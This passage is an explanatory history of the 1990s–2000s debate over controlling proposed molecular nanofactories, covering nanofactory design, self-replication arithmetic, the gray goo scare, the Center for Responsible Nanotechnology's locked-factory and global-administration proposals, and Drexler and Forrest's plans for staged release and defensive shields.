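# Control of molecular manufacturing and the risk that its controllers would dominate

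## What molecular manufacturing is and who debated its control

Molecular manufacturing, also called molecular nanotechnology or atomically precise manufacturing, is a proposed way of building products under computer control by placing molecules or single atoms exactly where a design calls for them. Its best-known proposed form is the nanofactory, a self-contained, roughly desktop-sized machine that would turn simple chemicals into finished goods and, on command, build more nanofactories. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler presented the idea to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the technical details in *Nanosystems* (1992). Nobody has built a nanofactory, and scientists disagree about whether anybody could.

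In the 1990s and 2000s, a fairly small group who took the prospect seriously argued about who should be able to use such machines. Some wanted an official body to decide what the machines could make. Others worried that whoever controlled the machines, or access to them, could dominate everyone else.

### How a nanofactory would work

Coal and diamond are both carbon and differ mainly in how their atoms are arranged. Yet casting, milling and grinding move atoms only in "great thundering statistical herds", as *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (MIT Technology Review, 1997) put it. Ordinary chemistry is more precise, but it still relies on molecules drifting through a liquid until they happen to meet.

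Molecular manufacturing would use positional chemistry, in which a stiff mechanical arm carries a reactive molecule to a chosen spot and presses it into place instead of letting it drift. *What is a Nanofactory?*, a web page of the Nanofactory Collaboration, the research network that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started in 2000, describes the cycle. A tool approaches the surface of the workpiece, adds or removes one or more atoms, withdraws, recharges and returns. Most designs would build diamond and similarly stiff solids from natural gas, propane or acetylene. Drexler came to dislike the popular phrase "atom by atom" for this process, calling it technically inaccurate because ordinary chemical processes also give atomically precise results without manipulating individual atoms.

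A fabricator is the device that would do the positional chemistry. The most detailed account of how fabricators might be combined into a factory is *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) by Chris Phoenix, a policy researcher. Rather than designing a fabricator, Phoenix assumed a cube about 200 nanometres across (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre) that can build a block of its own size, some 1.4 billion atoms, in about three hours. Even at a million atoms a second, a single fabricator would need more than a billion years to make one gram of anything. A useful factory therefore needs an enormous number of fabricators and a way to join what they make.

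The blocks are joined by convergent assembly, in which eight small blocks form one block twice as wide, eight of those form one twice as wide again, and so on. Phoenix's factory starts with 200-nanometre blocks and after 19 rounds has a solid about 10.5 centimetres across, which contains 8¹⁹, or roughly 1.44 × 10¹⁷, of the original blocks. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, calculated that 30 stages are enough to go from a nanometre to a metre, since the width grows by a factor of a billion and log₂(10⁹) is about 30.

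According to Freitas and Merkle, the lower stages can keep up despite handling many more pieces, because a machine half the size makes movements half as long and so finishes in half the time. Each assembly station takes its parts from four stations half its size. While the large station joins eight blocks, each of the four smaller ones can finish two, which makes the eight blocks needed for the next product. The same holds at every lower level. If handling a nanometre-sized block takes 100 nanoseconds, the last stage takes about 100 seconds, and a full production line could deliver a metre-sized object every 100 seconds or so.

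Most of Phoenix's factory is empty space. Its basic unit is a production module containing a computer, about 8,000 working fabricators and nearly 5,000 spares to replace those disabled by background radiation. Tubes run between the modules, with tiny gantry cranes to move and join the blocks, and coolant flows through the gaps. The factory would weigh about 9.4 kilograms, fit in a box just under a metre wide and make 4 kilograms of product in each three-hour cycle. The fabricators stay in place and depend on the factory for chemicals, power and instructions, which became important to the argument about safety.

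### Why most nanotechnology is something else

Molecular manufacturing is a different subject from the "nanotechnology" associated with sunscreen and government research budgets. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme, covers work to understand and control matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres, which includes carbon nanotubes, coatings and much of ordinary materials science. *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), an article in the Federation of American Scientists' Public Interest Report, calls this work "structural" nanotechnology and treats its risks as comparable to those of other new materials. Carbon nanotubes, for example, may be toxic, but they cannot make copies of themselves.

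Public money has gone overwhelmingly to the structural kind. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, an overview that the charity evaluator GiveWell published in June 2015, puts the initiative's budget for that year at more than 1.5 billion dollars. It reports no focused effort on molecular manufacturing, although some of the research was relevant to it. By then Drexler had more or less conceded the word "nanotechnology", observing in a conversation whose notes Open Philanthropy (2015) published that it now often meant substantially unrelated fields. The Nanofactory Collaboration still describes the nanofactory as "proposed", and dates the first comprehensive account of an experimental path to a working one to 2025.

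### The doubling arithmetic

Molecular manufacturing became a security question before any such machine was built because of the prospect of exponential manufacturing, in which factories build factories and capacity doubles repeatedly. The usual illustration goes back to Drexler's 1992 design. As Freitas and Merkle summarise it, a system weighing about 1 kilogram would make about 1 kilogram of product an hour. If it could make all of its own parts, it could copy itself in about an hour.

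One factory then becomes 2ⁿ factories after n hours, which is 1,024 after ten hours and a little over a million after twenty. After twenty-four hours there are 16,777,216 factories, half of them built in the final hour. At a kilogram each, they weigh about 16,800 tonnes.

The arithmetic behind the figure is correct, but the forecast is misleading, partly because the one-hour copying time belongs to an advanced design. Phoenix's more primitive factory needs three or four cycles of three hours to duplicate itself, so one factory becomes only four in a day. He called even the three-hour cycle "plausible, though not defensible", because nobody had a detailed fabricator to time. At nine to twelve hours per doubling, there would still be 16.8 million factories in nine to twelve days.

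Energy is a harder limit. Phoenix estimated the energy needed for production at about 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, rounded up to be conservative. A factory making a kilogram an hour would therefore draw 140 kilowatts. In the last hour of the example, 8.4 million factories are each building a copy, drawing nearly 1,200 gigawatts in total. Phoenix estimated that a square mile of desert receives more than 500 megawatts of sunlight on average and that collectors might convert half of it. On those numbers, the last hour would require about 4,700 square miles of collectors, already built and connected. Factories would have to be far more efficient to avoid this problem.

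Nearly all of that energy ends up as heat. Phoenix's tabletop model has to shed about 200 kilowatts while it runs. He proposed cooling it by pumping through almost two litres a second of a fluid containing tiny capsules of ice, which a separate machine would have to refreeze. Millions of such factories could not run side by side in a warehouse because they would produce too much heat.

Feedstock is less of a constraint. If the products are mostly carbon, making 16,800 tonnes of them requires about 22,400 tonnes of methane, an amount the gas industry handles routinely. Delivering the methane is difficult because half of it has to reach more than eight million machines within the last hour.

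An owner willing to wait could have the factories build their own power supply. Phoenix thought a factory-made solar collector might recover the energy used to make it in a few days. Each doubling would then take at least a few days, and at three days each, the full 24 doublings would take about ten weeks. This more cautious version of the example therefore takes weeks or months, rather than the day in the popular version. Growth would still be far faster than in any heavy industry to date, and it would favour whoever already controls power stations, gas pipelines and land.

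The first factory might also come soon after the first fabricator. Phoenix estimated that it would take 250 to 300 production cycles to get from a single fabricator to a full-sized factory, or about 40 days at three hours a cycle. This is a minimum that assumes "every design works correctly the first time", which is unlikely.

### From runaway machines to deliberate use

The early worry was about accidents. In *Engines of Creation*, the manufacturing machines were small replicators that could copy themselves. Drexler imagined one made of a billion atoms that handled a million atoms a second. In the passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, it floats in a bottle of chemicals and copies itself in a thousand seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion replicators. The copying stops when the chemicals in the bottle run out, so the greater fear was a replicator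 that could feed on the natural environment. Drexler wrote that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" might out-compete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust in days, a danger that people in the field had named the gray goo problem.

Fear of machines that multiply out of control is older than nanotechnology. Freitas and Merkle find it in every decade from the 1910s on, though they credit Drexler with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular-sized replicators. By 2003 gray goo was widely known. *Voices from the grass roots call for responsible nano policy* (2003), in the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest, described best-selling novelists and environmental campaigners competing to warn of nanotechnology's "dark side".

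Drexler and Phoenix answered in June 2004 with "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper in the Institute of Physics journal *Nanotechnology*. The Foresight Institute announced the paper to the press in *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004). They first distinguished growth in manufacturing capacity from free-living replication. A factory full of specialised machines, none of which can copy itself, can still produce the parts of a second factory when someone tells it to. Such a factory cannot move about or live off natural materials, and it does not mutate. Manufacturers therefore do not need to build anything resembling gray goo, and Drexler and Phoenix wanted a ban on building it.

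The engineering supports them here, because somebody would have to build gray goo on purpose. Phoenix later listed for GiveWell what a gray goo device would need beyond the chemistry: a microscopic mobile factory, an equally small plant for processing raw material, an onboard computer, and a system for harvesting what it needs from its surroundings. It would also have to be too small to clean up easily. All of these features are difficult to build, and none of them helps with making products such as laptops.

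Phoenix and Drexler concluded that weapons deserved more attention. Improved conventional arms, produced in quantity, would be easier to make than gray goo, and governments would pay for them. A year earlier, the Federation of American Scientists' article had also ranked all-out war fought with factory-built weapons as a greater danger than self-replicating pests. Drexler complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that the scare had diverted attention from serious matters, including strategic competition.

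Drexler and Phoenix continued to hold that physics permits runaway replicators, but they denied that manufacturing needs them or could produce them by mistake. Some readers took their 2004 paper for a recantation. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering overstated the change when they wrote in their report on nanotechnology that year that Drexler had "retracted his position". Phoenix told GiveWell in 2014 that someone would probably try to make gray goo eventually, but he expected other dangers from the technology to arrive well before it. Both men wanted molecular manufacturing developed, and gray goo was bad publicity for it. But their argument rests on what the machines would have to contain, which a reader can check without trusting their motives.

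When the factory design appeared, Mike Treder, who worked with Phoenix, described the new concern in *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*: "The factories can't run amok, but the people using them might." Engineers can prevent an accident by building a machine that is incapable of it. But a nanofactory that makes whatever its owner asks for is dangerous because it works as intended, so any policy remedy has to give somebody the power to restrict either what it will make or who may own it.

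### The groups behind the debate

Much of this argument took place through a few small organisations. Drexler and Christine Peterson, a writer on technology, helped found the Foresight Institute in California in 1986, the year *Engines of Creation* was published, to prepare the public for nanotechnology. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing followed in 1991 to support technical research. The two organisations were close, and the author's note to Drexler's *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* (2001) lists him as chairman of Foresight and research fellow of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. Neither organisation ever had much money. GiveWell found that 2013 revenue was 814,135 dollars at Foresight and 2,194 dollars at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing.

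Phoenix and Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) in December 2002. Treder had managed communications companies, and Phoenix directed the research. By Treder's account, CRN published papers, addressed the US Environmental Protection Agency and sent an invited submission to the Royal Society in its first year. Phoenix wrote the leading factory design, helped run the group that campaigned on its implications and co-wrote the 2004 paper with Drexler. CRN's agreement with Drexler about gray goo is therefore not an independent opinion.

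The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) differed from the older groups in making control its main business. In its founding announcement, *Non-profit formed to advance the safe use of nanotechnology* (2003), CRN looked forward to wide beneficial use of the technology, with "effective administration" to limit malicious use. For this, Phoenix and Treder envisioned a restricted nanofactory that would build only approved designs.

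## The case for locked nanofactories under an international administration

Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, argued that a restricted nanofactory could be safe enough for home use, and that its owners could be free to copy it without limit, as long as an official body, the administrator, approved every design it could build. They proposed putting factories everywhere, each with a built-in lock, instead of confining molecular manufacturing to a few guarded plants.

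### Regulating factories and products separately

Phoenix and Treder were responding to a study by Glenn Harlan Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee. *Forward to the Future* (2002) arranged the policy choices along one line, from abandoning the technology to leaving it unrestricted, so that any gain in safety meant losing some of the benefit. According to Phoenix and Treder, Reynolds thought some restriction would probably be necessary but warned that too much would encourage covert development, which would bring back the original dangers.

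Phoenix and Treder proposed a "two-dimensional" view, with separate controls on manufacturing capacity and on products. A nanofactory can copy itself, but most of its products cannot make anything. A car built by a nanofactory is no more likely to become gray goo than a steel one, so regulators could judge it much as they judge cars now. Phoenix and Treder suggested the Food and Drug Administration and Underwriters Laboratories, a private American safety-testing body, as models. The exceptional danger comes from the factory, because an unrestricted one can produce weapons, gray goo or another unrestricted factory.

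Some products would still need special restrictions. Weapons from a nanofactory would be far more effective than today's, and very small devices could become litter or be used to spy on people unnoticed. A product that included a general manufacturing capability would amount to an unregulated nanofactory, which Phoenix and Treder called "horrifyingly dangerous in the wrong hands". Regulation of products is therefore tied to regulation of manufacturing capacity, because mistakenly approving one such product would undo the limits on capacity.

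If the approvals are sound, however, the number of factories no longer matters. The restricted nanofactory is itself a product, so the administrator can approve it for unlimited copying, and every copy has the same lock. Exponential manufacturing could then proceed without a cap, and safety would depend on "choosing correctly which products to approve". This improves on a single scale running from a ban to unrestricted use, because households could have cheap goods without anybody having to trust them. But it shifts nearly all of the trust to the people who approve the products.

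### How the lock would work

The lock relies on how a nanofactory is built. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, CRN wrote that the fabricators would be "inert if removed or unplugged from the factory". Phoenix and Treder would put the restriction at the single interface through which all instructions enter the factory.

In the simplest version, the manufacturer builds a fixed library of safe designs into the factory, and the owner can make only those. Phoenix and Treder considered this fairly reliable but not very useful, because nobody could add a better water filter after the sale. The whole lock is also in the owner's possession, so somebody might take the factory apart and find a way to reprogram the library.

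They preferred to connect each factory to a central controller. The factory would have to request permission for every build and report its status. The administrator could then add new designs to the library, or stop permitting old ones, long after the factory was built.

A factory controlled by remote permissions must be able to tell real ones from forgeries. Phoenix and Treder relied on the kind of cryptography already used in smart cards and digital mobile phones. Each approved design would carry a digital signature, data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but any factory can check. The factory would verify that it was communicating with the real library and reject any file without a valid signature. An approved file could also carry conditions. A commercial design might require a payment, and a design still under development might work only for its inventor.

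The strictest version requires each factory to stay connected to a network and to disable itself permanently if it loses contact, so that a thief could not carry it off and study it. If somebody opened the case while the factory was still connected, it would report the attempt in real time, and Phoenix and Treder expected a failed attempt to lead to "immediate arrest of the perpetrator." The administrator could also remotely shut down every factory of a given model if someone found a security flaw in it. A physical connection would reveal each factory's location, so the administrator could apply different rules in different countries. Phoenix and Treder added that the factories, and even the products, could contain tracking devices.

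The self-disabling rule has a practical drawback that they did not discuss. They listed emergency and humanitarian aid among the main benefits of the technology, but earthquakes and wars tend to cut communications. A factory that permanently disables itself when it loses its connection would fail in those places. The administrator could relax the rule so that a disconnected factory only stopped until the connection returned, but then a thief would have an intact machine to work on.

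Phoenix and Treder concluded that engineers could make the control structure "virtually unbreakable". This is a bold claim, because the people who might try to break the controls would have the machines in their homes.

### Why designers would work in blocks

Locking nanofactories to a short list of official products would waste much of what the technology could do. Phoenix and Treder wanted large numbers of people, including amateurs, to innovate quickly without being able to design a new fabricator, so they proposed a minimum size for the pieces a designer may work with.

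The minimum they suggested is a block 1,000 atoms on a side, or a billion atoms in total. At the density of diamond, it would be about 180 nanometres wide, several times smaller than a bacterium. Phoenix's factory joins together blocks close to this size, so a design made of blocks translates easily into instructions for the machine.

Designers would combine blocks that someone else had designed and tested. They would give up little, since a single block could hold a tiny motor or a computer. Writing for the Federation of American Scientists, Phoenix compared the product designer to a software engineer, who does not think about the computer's transistors.

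Phoenix and Treder gave two reasons why this should be safe. Blocks of that size are too big to do the molecular manipulation that manufacturing requires or to take part in biochemical reactions. And as long as no block contains machinery for positional chemistry, nobody can combine blocks into a new kind of nanofactory. The second reason is more important because, as Phoenix noted in his article for the Federation, one block is big enough to contain an assembler, a device that can build a copy of itself from simple chemicals. A designer with access to a block like that could build a factory while obeying the size limit. The limit keeps designers from drawing a fabricator atom by atom, but the administrator also has to keep ready-made fabricators out of the catalogue.

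Both rules together still leave a gap, because a large machine can do chemistry on single atoms if its tip is fine enough. Phoenix and Treder themselves mentioned in *Revolution in a Box*, the futurist Jamais Cascio's interview with CRN, that Japanese researchers had been moving and bonding individual silicon atoms with scanning probe microscopes since 1994 (Cascio 2006). Such microscopes are far bigger than a block. Somebody could try to build the frame and motors of a similar instrument from permitted blocks and get the tip elsewhere.

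Under Phoenix and Treder's rule for such cases, any product that could manipulate chemicals or nanoscale parts would need careful control "even during the design phase". That is sensible, but the administrator would have to judge each case, whereas the appeal of the block rule was that a computer could enforce it.

Supervision would increase with the power of the design. Children could invent robots with a simplified kit, which Phoenix and Treder likened to Lego's programmable robot sets, and software alone could approve many of the results. The software would check each design's energy, power and mechanical soundness, and how much computing it contained. Designers of more powerful products would need an engineering certificate, which any responsible adult could obtain. Most of these products would go through a safety and efficacy assessment similar to today's. Phoenix and Treder expected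 requests for new kinds of nanoscale function to be rare, which would leave time to study each function before adding it to the design software.

### A medical tool from design to build

Phoenix and Treder gave rules but no worked example. A medical tool shows how the rules fit together. Phoenix had mentioned in his article for the Federation that a surgical robot with a full set of sensors could be smaller than a hypodermic needle. Suppose an engineer wants to make one.

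A designer working on a surgical robot first needs a certificate, because the children's kit doesn't allow such designs. Her design software offers blocks containing motors, sensors and computers, but none containing a fabricator. To make a prototype, she sends the design to the central library, which marks it as under development, so only she can build it. Her factory makes one in a few hours. She finds that the joint is too stiff and tries again the same day.

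When the design is ready, the software checks its energy, strength and computing power. A medical device also needs human review. In *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology*, Phoenix (2002) expected that even simple medical and hygiene products would need careful study, and he pointed to the institutional review boards that already examine experiments on human subjects. Reviewers assess a robot that only cuts and stitches much as they would assess a surgical instrument today. A robot that also assembles drug molecules inside the patient falls under the strictest controls, because its chemical ability could be used for illicit manufacturing.

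After approval, the engineer or her employer sets the licence fee. The file lists the countries that forbid the device, where no factory may build it. The administrator adds a condition that only a doctor may order the device, signs the file and places it in the global catalogue.

A surgeon elsewhere then orders the robot. The hospital's factory contacts the library, checks that the library is genuine, and requests permission. The library confirms that the request comes from a doctor, that the country allows the device and that the hospital has paid. The factory checks the signature and starts to build. If a patient's relative orders the same robot at home, the factory there does not build it, although the two factories are physically identical.

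The example also shows how many decisions the plan gives to the administrator, which certifies the engineer, chooses the blocks, sets the tests, records the national bans and recognises the doctor. Phoenix and Treder acknowledged that product approval, unlike the lock, "depends to some extent on human institutions".

### Why too much restriction would backfire

CRN argued strongly that even a competent administrator should not start with very few factories and very few approved designs, though this might seem safest. It worried that people who could not get a legal nanofactory would get an illegal one, which would have no lock.

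Part of the argument is about demand. A nanofactory could make water filters, mosquito nets and computers for very little, and billions of people lack such things. In his article for the Federation, Phoenix argued that a population shut out by trade protection, security policy or overcharging would have a strong incentive to "steal, duplicate or 'crack'" the technology. The more a product's price exceeded the cost of making it, the greater the reward for evading the rules would be. He had recent precedents. The entertainment industry was already losing control of its recordings, and the United States had just blocked an attempt at the World Trade Organization to get affordable medicines to poor countries.

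On the supply side, Phoenix thought a small tabletop factory might weigh two pounds and need less than a dollar's worth of methanol to make a copy. By his later estimate of 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, the copy would also take about 127 kilowatt-hours of electricity, or around 13 dollars at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, which is still very cheap. He concluded that smuggling would be impossible to prevent, because a small factory can make a bigger one and a big one can make thousands. Even if police intercepted 99 shipments out of 100, the remaining one could replace the others.

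CRN concluded that the first nanofactory must be available for widespread use. Phoenix wanted governments and companies to supply factories "as capable and flexible as possible" to the entire population. He thought some products should carry minimal taxes or royalties, preferably none. He also wanted volunteers to be allowed to design products and give them away, as Linux programmers do, partly because people who can get useful designs for free have less reason to look for an illegal factory.

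Phoenix and Treder applied the same reasoning to rival research projects. They expected a second, independent project to be much easier than the first, because other technologies would have advanced and everyone would know it could be done. They also thought it would be much more dangerous, because its builders might leave out the lock. Phoenix guessed in 2003 that a successful programme would require billions of dollars and several years, but that a decade later it might take only 100 million dollars, which many companies and countries could afford.

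The argument is persuasive about ordinary demand, because most people who want a nanofactory want cheap goods, and a locked factory would satisfy them. It is less persuasive about people who want forbidden products, such as weapons. A wide supply of locked factories would reduce the black market's customers to this more dangerous group, which should help the police, but it would not eliminate the market.

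Wide supply also gives more people a factory whose restrictions they can try to break. Phoenix and Treder admitted that anybody who found a way to build unapproved products could make an unrestricted factory and distribute copies. The black-market argument therefore holds only if the lock is very good, because handing out millions of factories with weak locks would quickly lead to a loss of control over the technology.

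A generous supply of civilian factories would not remove governments' military motive for developing molecular manufacturing, so CRN needed a separate answer for states. An army would want the technology for weapons and logistics, and Phoenix wrote that various militaries "would not hesitate to develop it" even if public pressure kept it out of consumer goods.

### One development programme and one administration

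CRN argued that states should build the first nanofactory together. In April 2003 it published a list of eleven risks from molecular manufacturing, including an unstable arms race. According to KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003), CRN concluded that an "early, closely guarded, international development program" would probably retain the most control in the long run.

The demands for a "closely guarded" project and for factories in every home apply at different times. During development, secrecy keeps anybody from leaving with an unlocked prototype. Once the locked version is ready, wide distribution removes the reason to build another. The programme has to come early as much for political reasons as for technical ones. Phoenix warned that a country with an established programme of its own would be less likely to join an international one. He also recognised how hard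 it would be to persuade military and political leaders to give up "some control in order to retain some control".

He hoped that a joint programme might help with arms control, "if nations could be restrained from developing independent, unmonitored" capability. That condition would be hard to meet, because a country that believes molecular manufacturing would bring it a decisive military advantage has a reason to join the common project and also run a secret one. The lock would not prevent this, since it restrains only the owners of locked factories. CRN's plan therefore needs inspection or enforcement between states before its technical part can work.

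A permanent administration would follow development. On 21 October 2003, CRN published *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology*, after Treder gave a talk at an academic conference in Darmstadt, Germany. CRN believed that no existing body could manage all the benefits and risks. "We don't need it today," Treder said, but he thought that creating a new body might take as long as twenty years. The Kurzweil Library's *CRN Calls for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* also quotes him as saying that the technology could arrive within ten or fifteen years.

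On those figures, the administration could come five to ten years too late, even if governments had started work at once. Treder concluded that they should hurry. But the delay would also be a problem for the plan, which calls for distributing the first nanofactory widely and quickly to preempt rivals. Until the administration existed, no one could approve the designs. CRN did not say what should happen in the interval.

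### Guardians, merchants and sharers

CRN also wrote about how the administration would work internally. Phoenix had worked out the scheme the year before Treder's Darmstadt paper, "Three Systems of Ethics". CRN also called the scheme "Three Systems of Action".

*Three Systems Of Ethics For Diverse Applications* (Phoenix 2002) starts from Jane Jacobs's book *Systems of Survival*, which distinguishes two codes of conduct. Guardian ethics suit governments, armies and police forces, which protect things that one side can gain only if another loses them. Guardians value loyalty and tradition, may use force and deception, and must not trade. Commercial ethics suit businesses, because both sides can gain from an exchange, as when someone with too much wheat trades with someone with too many eggs. Merchants value honesty, efficiency and contracts, and must not use force.

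Phoenix added information ethics for things that people can copy at almost no cost. A programmer who gives away a useful program still has it, and everyone else can have it too. People who work this way publish everything, collaborate with strangers, and care more about credit than payment.

Jacobs warned against mixing the codes. She described a police department that tried to increase efficiency by paying officers a bonus for each arrest, and the officers made many false arrests. Phoenix cited the Mafia, which uses both trade and force, as an extreme example of the same mistake. He concluded that each code needs its own organisations and that the different kinds should keep one another in check.

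Nanofactories would need guardians, companies and volunteers at once. Guardians would be needed to stop people building weapons. Companies would be needed to fund development and make the products pleasant to use, which they do well. But companies have no obligation to people who cannot pay, and Phoenix expected the greatest benefits to come from designs that cost nothing to copy, which volunteers would supply. His precedent was the Internet, which a government agency started and companies and hobbyists then built up. In the same way, guardians would regulate the nanofactory network, companies would charge tolls on it, and volunteers would improve it and fill it with free designs.

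Phoenix thought each group would do damage without the other two. Without guardians, somebody would eventually find a security hole or an unexpected way to use the technology as a weapon. If nobody could legally share designs, pirate networks would share them. If guardians restricted commerce too heavily, a black market would grow. The administrator therefore has to keep all three groups satisfied enough that none of them goes outside the system.

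The scheme usefully explains why a single police-like agency would administer the technology badly. It is less convincing as a plan for governing it, partly because Phoenix was undecided whether he was describing one organisation or several. An undated post on the Foresight Institute's website, signed "Chris" and evidently by Phoenix, proposes a single "interlateral organization" with guardian, commercial and information branches. Each branch would settle its own position on a question and then bargain with the others. Scientists and ethicists would advise but not vote. In *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology*, however, Phoenix wrote that even keeping several branches within one organisation would be difficult, and he called for several organisations with clear lines of responsibility. CRN's public call in 2003, like the post, was for a single administrative structure.

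The difference matters because the locked factories in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* accept designs from whoever can sign on behalf of a single central library. If the guardians alone hold the signing key, the companies and volunteers can complain about a refusal but cannot overrule it. If all three groups must sign, any one of them can block a product. Phoenix and Treder did not say who would hold the key, so CRN's plan leaves unclear how the balance of power among the three groups would apply to the factories.

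### Who would appoint the administrators

CRN plainly did not want one country or company to end up in charge. It defined responsible nanotechnology in five parts, which Treder (2006), in *Irresponsible Nanotechnology*, repeated:

- effective precautions against a new arms race
- whatever is necessary to prevent a monopoly "by one nation, one bloc of nations, or one multinational corporation"
- sharing the benefits as widely as possible
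- sensible global regulation to deal with effects on the environment
- precautions against severe economic disruption and the suffering it would cause

An international administration is meant to serve the second aim, since no single member would own the technology. But the administrator would have a monopoly over permission to build, which the definition does not cover. Phoenix and Treder had warned that if "the wrong people" could manufacture anything they wanted, they could rule the world. Developing new blocks and new models of factory requires building unapproved things, so the plan gives a small group that ability. CRN warned that such power could become oppressive, so it is surprising how little it wrote about choosing the people who would hold it.

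The Foresight post comes closest to describing how the administration would be run. The guardian branch would include representatives of all the major industrial countries and as many others as possible, and the commercial branch might resemble a large consortium. The post does not say who would choose the volunteers' representatives, and it is hard to see who could, since volunteers have no government or board to speak for them. At the top level, the organisation would rely on a balance of power "rather than democracy", although each branch could vote internally. It would conduct surveillance, inspect military programmes, and certify both products and developers. The post does not specify terms of office, a procedure for removing an official, a court of appeal or a rule for resolving a deadlock between branches. Phoenix asked his readers for help in "filling in the details".

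Phoenix saw the danger of an organisation outgrowing its role. In *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology* he wrote that a nanotechnology police force would need "broad powers to exert force on random people or property" and that it was crucial that the force be incorruptible. He expected that an organisation that overreached would eventually fail, as the Soviet Union had, but that molecular manufacturing would develop too quickly for the world to wait. If the organisation held power in the wrong area for even a few years, others might be tempted into "a radical and destructive solution". Something outside the organisation therefore has to constrain it. Phoenix observed that governments normally do this but are themselves guardians, with a guardian's blind spots, and he did not propose a substitute.

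*Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* promised further papers with recommendations for the administration. By 2006 CRN had instead turned to outside experts, recruiting more than sixty of them to a task force. Its first project was a set of about twenty essays on the dangers that most worried its members. Treder (2006), in an article for a Terasem journal, described a study in which the experts would define the problems, compare policies and look for solutions that worked together, after which CRN would publish recommendations. This was a reasonable approach for a volunteer organisation with two founders and no paid staff, but it meant that CRN still had only a research plan for the constitution of what would be the most powerful regulator in history.

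CRN's confidence in the administration itself declined. Treder (2008), in *Nanotechnology and the Potential for Global Governance*, recalled that most people had dismissed the early proposals as "unachievable, ill-advised, or both". He was cautiously optimistic that international opinion was moving towards common standards, but now wrote that a global administration might not be necessary. In the abstract of *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix propose only "some form of international regulation", which they say "may be required".

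## The case for a lead by cooperating democracies and for defensive systems

CRN's plan required rival governments to join one programme before any of them had a nanofactory. Drexler had earlier proposed a strategy that depended less on agreement between rivals. In chapters 11 and 12 of *Engines of Creation*, he argued that somebody would develop molecular manufacturing even if cautious countries refused to. He therefore wanted democracies to cooperate, develop it first, and use their lead to prepare defences before the technology spread.

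David Forrest turned the strategy into a regulatory plan in *Regulating Nanotechnology Development* (1989), a paper for a law and technology course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He rejected a worldwide ban because governments would want the benefits and would fear that others might gain military superiority. Inspectors could not verify a ban, because researchers could hide the work in small laboratories. A ban would also have to cover much of science, since fields as different as microscopy and computational chemistry lead towards the same machines. If only the democracies slowed down, a country without a free press would be more likely to succeed first, and nobody could be certain it would not use the technology to oppress its neighbours.

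The democracies would have to cooperate because they might otherwise race one another. The Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of a book that Drexler co-wrote in 1991, describes a scenario in which Japan leads, Europe follows with some hostility, and the United States hurries to catch up. All sides start military research, some of it secret. Strategists who play out the possible wars are shaken by what a technologically superior side could do.

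### Releasing the technology in stages

Drexler's early writing centres on programmable assemblers that could build almost anything. The leading force is whoever is ahead when the first assembler works. At that point nobody would have a defence against hostile assemblers, and anyone who stole one could make as many as they liked. Drexler wanted the leading force to be far enough ahead of its rivals to release the technology gradually, adding safeguards as it went.

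The public could have limited assemblers early on. A limited assembler makes one kind of product, and nobody can reprogram it. Forrest gave the example of a machine that turns a bucket of raw material into food. Where a machine had to copy itself, Drexler suggested that engineers cap the number of copies or make the machine depend on rare molecules. Forrest's example of a safety standard was a cap of 20 generations, which would let one machine become about a million (2²⁰) before the copying stopped.

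Inventors would need more freedom, so Drexler proposed the sealed assembler laboratory, a container that lets information in and out but no atoms. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* explains that it could be very small, since a few cubic microns would be a large workspace for molecular machines, and a wall one centimetre thick would be like a wall kilometres thick to a person. A spark of static electricity could incinerate the contents. People could try nearly anything inside without a committee's approval, so they would have little reason to build their own assemblers.

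The laboratory's seal keeps machines in, but somebody could still perfect a dangerous replicator inside and leave with the design. The design is harmless only while its owner lacks an unrestricted assembler to build it. Forrest therefore wanted heavy security around the few "open" assemblers that would turn approved designs into products.

Open assemblers could become widely available only after the leading force had built an active shield. Drexler compared this defence to white blood cells, since its machines would seek out and destroy dangerous replicators. It would have to be automatic because an attack might take minutes or seconds. The replicators Drexler described in 1986 would double in number every thousand seconds, so a response that came an hour late would face about twelve times as many machines. Engineers would design a shield by running both sides of an arms race in the laboratory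 until they found a defence that reliably won.

Forrest expected regulation to be strictest before the shield existed. While there were assemblers but no sealed laboratories, inspectors would work on site at the most important development centres. They would work in teams, receive good pay and rotate between sites to make corruption less likely. Most of this supervision could end once the laboratories were ready, and many of the remaining controls could end once the shield was in place. CRN later wanted a permanent administrator to approve designs. Forrest's plan depends far more on the shield working, because the shield would mostly replace the regulator.

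Forrest saw that the shield's cost would depend on how densely its machines were spread. His example of a very dense shield had several machines in every cubic micron of matter on the planet. If each machine contained a billion atoms at the density of diamond, three per cubic micron would take up nearly 2 per cent of the volume of that matter, which is absurd. A sparser shield is more plausible, but it would let an outbreak do local damage before enough machines arrived. Forrest accepted this and suggested using safety standards to decide who should pay for the damage.

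### The Foresight Guidelines and the broadcast architecture

Until a shield existed, safety would depend on the design of the machines. In February 1999 the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a workshop in Monterey, California, to write rules for developers. The twelve participants included Drexler, Merkle, Peterson and Reynolds. *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced the first public version.

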